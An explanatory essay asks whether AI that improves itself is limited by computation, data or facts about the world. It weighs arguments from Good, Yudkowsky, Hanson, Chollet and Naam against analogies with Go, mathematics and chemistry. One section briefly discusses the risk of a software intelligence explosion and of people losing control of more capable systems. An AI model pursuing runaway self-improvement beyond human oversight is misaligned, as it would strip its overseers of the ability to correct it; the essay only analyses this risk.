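# Is self-improving AI limited by knowledge of the world or by computation?

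## What could limit an AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea dates from the 1960s, when machines could do none of this work, but they now do some of it. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. A shortage of good ideas, computers, or knowledge of the world could limit how far and how fast the process goes.

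METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers call AI self-improving whenever a model helps to improve models at all, while others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential or for a process that runs without people. The broad sense suits a discussion of limits because the process can reach a limit long before it runs without people.

### Good's argument

The argument that such a process would run away comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good based his paper on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, and later writers usually date it to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could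 design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints it.

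Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input becomes a bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", has argued that the process should either level off or explode, because a gradual rise would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The economist Robin Hanson instead expects improvements to accumulate slowly, according to a summary of their disagreement on the forum LessWrong.

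Good also treated design as thinking and nothing else. A modern AI system takes a good deal besides thinking.

### How companies make a model today

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. The UK government noted in a discussion paper on frontier AI that sophisticated abilities emerge from this training alone. A later stage of training uses a verifier, an automatic check of whether an answer is right. The model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, the verifier marks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with a number of the past year's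 gains in those two subjects.

Training compute is the computing power used to train a model. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, through better methods or better data, which is called algorithmic progress. By one measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

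The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Before that run, companies try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on this computing in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12.3% and 22.6%. Three companies are a small sample, and these spending figures may overstate how much computation goes into exploration, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run. Still, a large part of the money evidently goes toward finding out what to train. Experimental compute is the computing power that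 companies use to try out research ideas.

AI companies also use chips to run finished models for customers and their own staff. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use.

Research labour is the thinking that goes into AI research, such as choosing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the result. It is distinct from computing power when people do it, but the distinction blurs when AI does it, because an AI researcher is itself a model running on chips. A company must then decide whether to use a given chip to run the AI researcher or to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count running models for research as a separate input, and they found no public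 data on what share of labs' budgets goes to it.

The remaining input is data, the material a model learns from. Much of it records what people have written, done or measured. A company can also use computing power to generate training data with its own models, at least where a verifier can filter out the mistakes.

More of one input does not always make up for too little of another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a ten-week research project consists of nine weeks of thinking and coding and one week of waiting for training runs, infinitely fast thinkers would still need one week, so the project could become at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already met a mild case of this, because Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. But a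 better thinker might need fewer or smaller experiments, which would shorten the wait. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate from the records of four labs how easily thinking can replace research computing in this way.

### Procedures, computation and facts

A researcher, human or machine, might fail to answer a question because nobody has found an efficient procedure, meaning a method that gets a good answer with far less computation than working out every possibility. Even the best available procedure might need more computation than current computers can provide, or the answer might depend on a fact about the world that nobody has observed. More thought can supply a missing procedure and more chips can supply missing computation, but someone has to observe the missing fact.

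In fixed-rule fields, known rules settle every answer, so at least in principle progress requires only better procedures, not new observations. Go is the standard example. A big enough computer could play out every continuation and pick the best move, but no real computer comes near to doing so. Good play therefore takes a procedure that needs far less computation, and the program AlphaGo Zero learned one by playing against itself, without studying human games. Formal mathematics is similar. A machine could in principle write out every possible proof, shortest first, and would eventually prove any theorem that follows from the axioms. Mathematicians get there sooner because they have better ideas about where to look. In both fields, checking a finished result takes little computation. Counting the board gives the winner of a Go game, and a proof checker goes through a proof line by line and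 accepts or rejects it.

By that definition, much of chemistry would count as well. Physicists have had the equations that govern electrons and atoms since the 1920s. But the computation needed to solve them exactly grows very steeply with the size of the molecule, so chemists use approximations where they can and run experiments where they cannot. An experiment can show in seconds a result that a computer could not calculate in years. The equations already implied that result, so the chemist is using measurement as a substitute for computation.

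In medicine, according to Anthropic, an AI cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use just by becoming more intelligent. Even a computer with unlimited power and the laws of physics would need facts about the patients it was simulating, including their genes, diets, habits and other medicines. Many of these facts have not been recorded. Someone has to collect them, and some do not exist yet.

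The line between lacking a procedure and lacking computation can move. If somebody discovers a fast and accurate approximation for a class of molecules, that part of chemistry becomes more like Go. It is hard to tell in advance which long calculations have a shortcut. A chemist who has spent thirty years looking for one without success has some evidence that none exists, but not a proof, and a much better thinker might reasonably try again. The line between lacking computation and lacking facts is firmer, because a faster calculation can't supply a missing observation.

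### Where AI research falls

AI research seems to be a fixed-rule field because its experiments run inside computers. The training program, the data and the starting numbers determine the resulting model, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. If an automatic test scores the model, they also determine the score. So in principle a researcher could work out which of two designs will score higher without learning anything new about the world.

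Researchers usually have to train both designs to learn which is better. Arithmetic determines the answer, just as physics determines the outcome of a chemical reaction, but in both cases the result is hard to work out without running the experiment. In AI research, the experiment is a training run, which takes place on computers and may cost millions of dollars. If someone found a way to predict how a design will turn out without much computation, AI research would become more like Go. If no such method exists, it will remain more like chemistry, and the supply of chips will limit how fast it advances.

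The answer may differ for different parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing a model's architecture, its basic internal plan, where results are harder to check. A programmer who speeds up a piece of code can time it and compare its output with the old version within minutes. But some of the easily checked work leaves little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

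Self-improving AI can also resemble medicine, depending on what the improved system is supposed to do. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismissed the prospect of runaway self-improvement as "nonsense", arguing that a system would also have to enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. Salvaggio similarly doubts that models' improvement at tasks a program can mark means they have improved at the other things self-improvement requires. These objections count against the idea of a machine that becomes good at everything by thinking, but they count less against the self-improvement loop itself, which needs only the abilities used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds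 back its usefulness in the wider economy.

If AI systems come to build their successors without human help, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on the availability of compute "or the speed of discovering various efficiencies" in algorithms. The forecast leaves open which of these will be the limit. Chip production would constrain the pace only if the limit is compute.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would greatly slow progress over the following twelve months, but that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the conclusion. METR was confident that the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models had not come from faster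 growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This does not show that AI could keep improving itself without new chips. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so nobody has yet seen what the same researchers and models would achieve with a fixed supply of computing.

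### Why the pace matters

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that how quickly AI progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Some of those risks are catastrophic, including the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Methods for preventing this take time to develop and test. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

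The most worrying case is a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives accelerating progress on a roughly fixed stock of computers, without waiting for new hardware. Estimates of its speed vary enormously. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers put the possible speed-up at between two and twenty times. It also cites Tom Davidson, of the nonprofit Forethought Research, who thinks capabilities could grow a thousandfold within a year. At a rate near the highest of these estimates, a law that took two years to pass would cover systems that were already obsolete.

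An AI that needs more chips to improve itself has to wait for factories, power stations and money. Anthropic's filing describes computing capacity that the company bought twelve to eighteen months before using it. If the AI needs new facts about the world instead, it has to wait for the studies that produce them, and a long-term drug study takes decades. Either delay would give governments and safety researchers more time, though perhaps not much more, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

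Dependence on chips should also make the process easier to see, because contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars are hard to hide. A lab can much more easily hide what it uses the chips for. Anthropic, which wants rival labs to be able to verify a joint pause, concedes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that they use general-purpose equipment.

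## The argument that AI research resembles mathematics and Go

If AI research is like Go, a good enough thinker could do most of it without waiting for new chips or new facts.

1. People know the rules of computation completely.
2. Good reasoning has an exact mathematical definition, though no computer can carry it out.
3. Designing a better AI therefore means finding a cheap procedure that comes closer to this ideal.
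4. A good enough thinker can find such procedures mostly by thinking.
5. So an AI that improves itself needs little new knowledge of the world.

This argument comes from several texts, most of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the speed of future AI progress in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky developed his side in a technical report in 2013, and in 2017 he defended it against François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras.

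Hardly anyone disputes that people know the rules of computation, since engineers designed the chips. But this premise alone doesn't show that AI research can do without experiments, because physicists also know the rules that govern molecules, and chemists still run experiments. The argument needs its other premises to explain why AI research is different from chemistry.

### The ideal reasoner

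In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a definition of ideal prediction. Suppose a predictor sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the next digit. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have printed the string so far, and it halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

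$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x$ is the string so far, $U$ is a general-purpose computer, $p$ is any program whose output on that computer begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. To get the probability that the next digit is 0, one adds a 0 to the string, works out $M$ for the longer string and divides by $M$ for the original.

In a simplified example, only two programs fit the string 0101010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 five times, then only 1s. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of about 99.9%. The full method weights infinitely many programs in the same way. Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of this approach, wrote that it "formally solves the problem of sequence prediction" in an abstract that appears in *Lecture Notes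 on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025).

Hutter's AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes AIXI as an agent that takes actions in an unknown world and receives observations and rewards. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler worlds more weight, updates those weights as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No other agent does better on average across all these worlds when simpler worlds count for more, though another agent may well do better in a particular world.

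No computer can run either method, however fast it is. There are infinitely many programs to check, and some of them run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. As a computer tries more programs for longer, its estimate of $M(x)$ rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below that value it still is. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power to produce steady gains in intelligence.

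So good reasoning does have a definition, at least for an agent whose goal is to maximise a reward, and building a better AI may partly mean getting closer to that ideal. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and Genewein and colleagues argue that training on internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of the ideal. They also concede that this theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not supply a recipe for building a modern combustion engine.

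The ideal reasoner also needs facts. AIXI starts out ignorant of the world it is in, and it runs experiments when it expects the knowledge to be useful later. Solomonoff's method makes the best possible use of data, on average, but it still needs data. Yudkowsky himself says it would do well in any world that a program could describe in substantially fewer bits than the predictor has observed. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore need a lot of data to predict a complicated world well.

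The weights also depend on the choice of computer $U$, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This dependence stops mattering with enough data, but a practical system may not have enough. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a predictor on it. This is reasonable, but it means that someone who wants to approximate ideal reasoning with little computation may have to start by gathering facts.

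### What a rulebook can teach

The comparison with Go depends on the idea that a reasoner can learn a great deal without receiving any new information, which looks impossible under the standard theory of information.

The rules of Go fit on a page. If the information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, a complete guide to perfect play contains hardly more information than the rules, because a short program could in principle work out perfect play from them. Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is based on how unpredictable a message is, gives a similar answer, because a computation that involves no chance cannot increase it. Yet a beginner who has read the rules plays terribly, and professionals spend their lives learning what follows from them.

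*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same puzzle with chess. The program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and a short training procedure, without any human games. It acquired megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, yet by the standard measures it learned almost nothing. The paper attributes the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing about perfect play from a Go master, because it would already have worked it out.

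Finzi and colleagues instead measure information relative to an observer with a fixed computing budget. Of all the models the observer could run within that budget, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the length of both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that model. It measures the structure that the observer can learn. The rest of the data's information looks like noise to that observer, even if a simple rule produced it. They estimate epiplexity roughly as the area between a model's prediction error curve during training and the curve's final level.

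The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They applied three such rules for 48 steps to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly because there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to apply.

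The result for rule 54 supports the comparison with Go. A reasoner with limited computing power can learn something from the consequences of rules it already has, so it may be able to improve without new observations. But rule 30 is equally simple and well understood, and the models found no shortcut to its results. Knowing the rules of a field therefore does not show that there are efficient procedures left to discover.

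AI research seems to lie somewhere between these two cases. Researchers have found scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance improves as they train it with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues call these laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. People can therefore partly predict the results of training. But a formula for making one design bigger saves little work compared with knowing which of a hundred new designs to build. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, and Finzi and colleagues caution that this structure may not be useful for a particular task.

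### Returns on thinking

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky used chess to argue that thought can find the shortcuts. A reader had observed that people seem to improve their chess rank in proportion to the time they study, while a search program needs exponentially more computation for the same gain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly searched through sequences of moves. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about thirty, unless the program can skip some branches. Yudkowsky wrote that Kasparov instead searched "the compressed regularities of chess". He expected progress to jump once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do, because it could then search for better designs the way Kasparov searched for moves.

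The argument explains well why insight can beat brute force, but it explains less about where insight comes from. Kasparov knew the regularities of chess because he had played and studied thousands of games, and a game of chess is an experiment that takes few resources.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improved intelligence to improve itself again. He compared this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

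Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case. In many computer science problems, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computation. Suppose an AI doing *w* units of work improves itself by only log(*w*), the natural logarithm. With 1,000 units, it gains about 6.908. Adding that gain to the work raises the improvement to about 6.915, and another round changes almost nothing. He called this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, published a similar objection by a writer with a background in complexity theory, who found it very plausible that machine design would show the same diminishing returns as chess.

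Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution as evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out. He argued that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a drastic oversimplification. A bigger problem with using the argument to show that AI research is like Go is that natural selection involves no thinking. It works by testing each change on living animals in the real world, over millions of years. At most, the evolutionary record shows that good designs kept appearing under constant testing, which is also what we would expect if progress depends on experiment.

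Mathematics supplies better evidence. Computer scientists had based many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and an internal Claude model had found the core of it without human input. So a faster procedure existed, and AI systems found it without any new observation of the world. The procedure might still be far too slow for practical use, but its discovery is a reason not to assume that a shortcut doesn't exist just because experts have failed to find one.

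### Self-improvement by proof

If thinking alone were enough, an AI might improve itself the way mathematicians establish theorems, by proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a system, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring how well things go. While one part of the program works on its ordinary task, another searches for a proof that switching to some new code now will lead to a higher expected score than keeping the old code. When it finds one, it switches. The new code may include a better method of searching for proofs, so one improvement can make the next easier to find. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes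 a change that lowers its expected score.

This is realistic for a few kinds of improvement. A programmer can sometimes prove that a faster version of some code always gives the same answers as the original. But most improvements in AI are not like that. Researchers adopted the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because it did better in tests, and nobody had a proof that it would. To prove in advance that a new design will answer people's questions better, the machine would need axioms about what people ask, what they mean and which answers are correct, and nobody knows how to write these down.

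AI's recent successes with hard theorems remove one objection to the Gödel machine's practicality, that finding proofs is too difficult. They don't help where nobody can state the theorem to be proved. Even where someone can, Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine could miss a useful change. A practical system therefore has to accept changes on weaker evidence than proof, usually from tests, and testing a new training method requires a training run.

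### Culture, content and AlphaGo Zero

Chollet rejected the idea of a mind that improves itself by thinking. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as much as on a brain, and that our environment is now the bottleneck. Children who grow up without human company, for example, do not develop normal human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance on average over all possible problems.

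Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argued that the theorem is irrelevant because it gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, and ours has patterns. He illustrated this with a biased coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Someone using the rule starts out knowing nothing about the coin, but if it lands heads 73% of the time, a couple of hundred tosses are enough for them to predict about as well as someone who knew the 73% from the beginning. The same rule works for any other bias.

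This answers the argument from the theorem. The example of children in the wild is also weaker than it looks. Children have reliably grown up among other people, so natural selection never favoured brains that could do without them, but an engineer might still design one. Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but he correctly objected that Chollet had not shown that it needs a lot, or that acquiring it takes decades rather than days. Yudkowsky had not shown that a little experience is enough, either, and the observer in his coin example had to watch two hundred tosses.

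Yudkowsky's main evidence on this point was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned over centuries. He saw no sharp boundary between learning Go and learning to think, and asked why a future "AGI Zero" should not surpass human knowledge of how to reason and do science in the same way. He added that human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it had no outside teacher.

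The analogy with civilisation fails because AlphaGo Zero and civilisation discovered their mistakes in different ways. When AlphaGo Zero played badly it lost, and the rules of Go determined the result immediately, with almost no computation. When doctors had a false theory of disease, patients died, and it could take centuries for anyone to work out why. Civilisation learned without alien teachers by checking its ideas against the world. An AI will also need such checks to improve its reasoning about the world, although for many purposes it can probably use the results that people have already written down.

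Hanson's objection was about how much an AI knows. In 2008 he defended Douglas Lenat, who had built a self-modifying program in the early 1980s and concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat later built Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense facts that his staff entered by hand. If Lenat was right, a cleverer design would not get far without this kind of knowledge. But Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

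AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's mind. He replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperformed humans at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Doing most of the work in an economy would still take complicated combinations of many tools, and he saw no reason to think that the latest tool was nearly the last. He later made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he described the key to intelligence as having many tools that are not fully general.

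Later language models are evidence against both sides. Hanson and Lenat seem to have been wrong about the design. One fairly simple kind of network, trained in one general way, now writes programs, translates and proves theorems, and nobody had to build a separate tool for each job or type in the facts by hand. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules of Go, the models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had written, so accumulated content mattered a great deal. It is still unclear whether a system that has absorbed this content needs much more from outside to improve AI. That question is narrower than the one Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about, and more favourable to Yudkowsky.

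### Thinking in place of experiments

Yudkowsky had already suggested in 2008 that people make poor use of the experimental data they have. A reader objected in the comments that an AI could think up any number of hypotheses but would still have to test them, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a fuller answer in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that experiments take time no matter how fast one thinks, but argue that a good thinker can make experiments quicker or unnecessary. A good thinker might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with many quick and less reliable ones, or run several experiments at once and untangle the results afterwards. Sometimes it can build a device that works whichever theory is true.

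Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity as an example. They point out that careful thinkers already had good reason to believe Einstein's theory before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This is a fair example of thought making a new experiment less necessary. But Einstein could use the figures for Mercury only because astronomers had spent a very long time measuring its position. Thought can replace a new observation when an earlier one already implies the same answer.

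Their comparison of software with space probes is closer to AI research. Programmers try things out constantly because each attempt takes little effort. Engineers who build a space probe get one launch, so they think much harder beforehand and usually succeed. Perhaps AI researchers run so many experiments because they can, and would think more if chips were scarce. That is a real possibility, but the engineers can calculate an orbit precisely from a theory that people have tested for centuries, while nobody has a comparable theory of which new AI design will train well.

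Working out a missing fact by thought can also take a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues trained a model on rows of cells that had gone through four steps of rule 30, and hid some of the starting cells. The model could still infer the hidden cells from the final row as it read along. But the computation it needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it had to consider every combination. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Looking at the cells would have taken far less computation. Rule 30 is an unusually hard case, but in other problems the model found ways to infer what was missing with less computation.

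Yudkowsky has never claimed that computer experiments would stop mattering. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, he imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and can use computers but cannot do any new physics or biology. He guessed that AI progress might then speed up fiftyfold. By Amdahl's law, that speedup would result if about 2% of the time in AI research now went to waiting for computers and the waiting did not shrink. He expected the fast researchers to run smaller experiments, which would shorten the waiting, so the current share could be above 2% and still fit his guess. He also guessed that chips a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at the time at most fivefold. He offered no data for any of these figures, and they date from before companies spent billions of dollars a year on research computing.

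The weakest premise is therefore that a good thinker can find better procedures mostly by thinking. An AI researcher with a hundred promising designs can cut the list to ten by thinking, but then usually has to train those ten to find the best. Training them still takes as much computation, even though people know the rules of computation, good reasoning has something like a formal ideal, and improving AI may require few new facts about the outside world because so much is already on record. The clearest successes of pure thought come from Go and mathematics, where checking an answer takes little computation, and from cases like Einstein's, where the observations already existed.

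## The argument that AI research resembles chemistry

In April 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the physical laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known. He said the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In the same passage, which the University of Rochester reprints, he called for approximate methods that could explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

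Chemists have found many such methods since then, and they still run experiments. If AI research is like chemistry, an AI that knows the rules of computation will still have to wait for computers. There are two reasons to think the fields are alike. First, the work of designing a better mind may grow much faster than the mind improves, just as the work of calculating a molecule's behavior grows much faster than the molecule's size. Second, AI researchers, like chemists, mostly find out what works by trying it.

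### The cost of computing a molecule

Electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each one depends on where the others are. An exact description of a molecule must give a number for every possible arrangement of its electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each of the three dimensions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million possible arrangements, and the ten electrons of a water molecule have 10³⁰.

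*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2014 that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. On the crude grid, each extra electron multiplies the work by 1,000, so a trillion times more computing power is enough for four more electrons.

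Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory, their most popular method, uses the overall density of electrons instead of their joint arrangements, and the computation in its standard form grows as the cube of the molecule's size. Coupled-cluster theory, which chemists often use to check other methods, accounts for how electrons avoid one another, and the computation in its usual version grows as the seventh power. Naam mentioned that the computation for the fastest methods grows as the square, but these methods are also the least accurate.

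| Work grows as the | Work for a molecule twice as big | Work for a molecule eight times as big | Increase in size that a trillion times more computing allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| square | 4 times | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |
| cube | 8 times | 512 times | 10,000 times |
| seventh power | 128 times | about 2.1 million times | about 52 times |

If a calculation takes an hour for a small molecule, a molecule eight times as big takes three weeks with the cubic method and about 240 years with the seventh-power method. In *From Alchemy to AIchemy*, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik (2026) notes that even approximate calculations for one medium-sized molecule can take hours on a modern computer cluster. He puts the number of molecules that chemists could practically make between 10⁶⁰ and 10¹⁸⁰, which is too many to calculate.

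Chemists can often skip a calculation by running an experiment, but AI researchers can't, because a training run is itself a calculation and uses the same chips. However, AI researchers can stop a training run, read every number in the network and repeat the run almost exactly, which chemists can't do with the electrons in a flask.

### Chemistry's own shortcuts

Some chemistry problems that looked hopeless turned out to have procedures that need little computation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Simulating the folding atom by atom takes an enormous amount of computation, and measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2014 Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard. Six years later DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many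 proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them, often within minutes.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from data instead of solving Dirac's equations. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had measured over roughly fifty years and put in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It also compares the protein's sequence with related sequences that biologists had collected from other species. Natural proteins are probably an easy case, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably. Predicting the shape of an arbitrary chain could be as hard as Naam thought.

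More recent models learn from calculations instead of measurements. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations that took about six billion hours of processor time. A model trained on such calculations can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, is a learned replacement for one of the formulas in density functional theory, trained on results from slower, more accurate methods.

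Chemistry does have fast procedures, but they depend on measurements or long calculations that someone had to do first. They are most reliable for molecules similar to the ones used to develop them, and a chemist who wants something very different has to go back to the slow methods or the laboratory. Aspuru-Guzik, whose group has built an AI agent that helps plan and run electrochemistry experiments, expects AI chemists to need physical tools however good they become at forming hypotheses.

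Open Molecules 2025 is the closer parallel to AI research because it required no new facts about the world. An AI company could likewise train many small models and use the results to predict which designs will work. This might save a great deal of computation later, but the company would first have to do the training.

### Naam's square law

Naam thought that designing minds might be as hard as computing molecules. He didn't expect runaway AI in his lifetime, though people assumed he did because he wrote novels about brain implants and taught at Singularity University, according to the excerpt in SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014). In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he said that smarter-than-human machines were certainly possible in principle but "tremendously harder and further away" than the most enthusiastic people believed.

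His argument, which Gwern reproduces, defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. Suppose the difficulty of building a mind grows as the square of its ability, so that a mind of ability 2 is four times as hard to build as a mind of ability 1. Suppose also that a mind of ability 1 can build one of ability 2. It can then handle a difficulty of 4 in some fixed period. A mind of ability 2 gets twice as much done and can handle a difficulty of 8, so its successor has an ability of √8, or 2.83. Each mind follows from the last by

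$$a_{n+1} = 2\sqrt{a_n}$$

and the sequence goes 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. It gets closer and closer to 4 but never passes it, because a mind of ability 4 could only build another of ability 4. If difficulty grew in plain proportion to ability, each mind would be twice as able as the last, forever. One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, plotted several such rules, and Naam reported that every rule except the proportional one levelled off.

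The mathematics is right, but ability could level off at almost any height, because the ceiling depends on two numbers that chemistry doesn't provide. The first is the power *p* that relates difficulty to ability. If difficulty grows as ability to the power *p*, with *p* above 1, and the other assumptions stay the same, the ceiling is 2 to the power *p*/(*p* − 1). That is 2.83 for the cube, 8 for a power of 1.5, and 2,048 for a power of 1.1. The second number is the size of the first step. Under the square law, if a mind of ability 1 could build one of ability 10, the ceiling would be 100.

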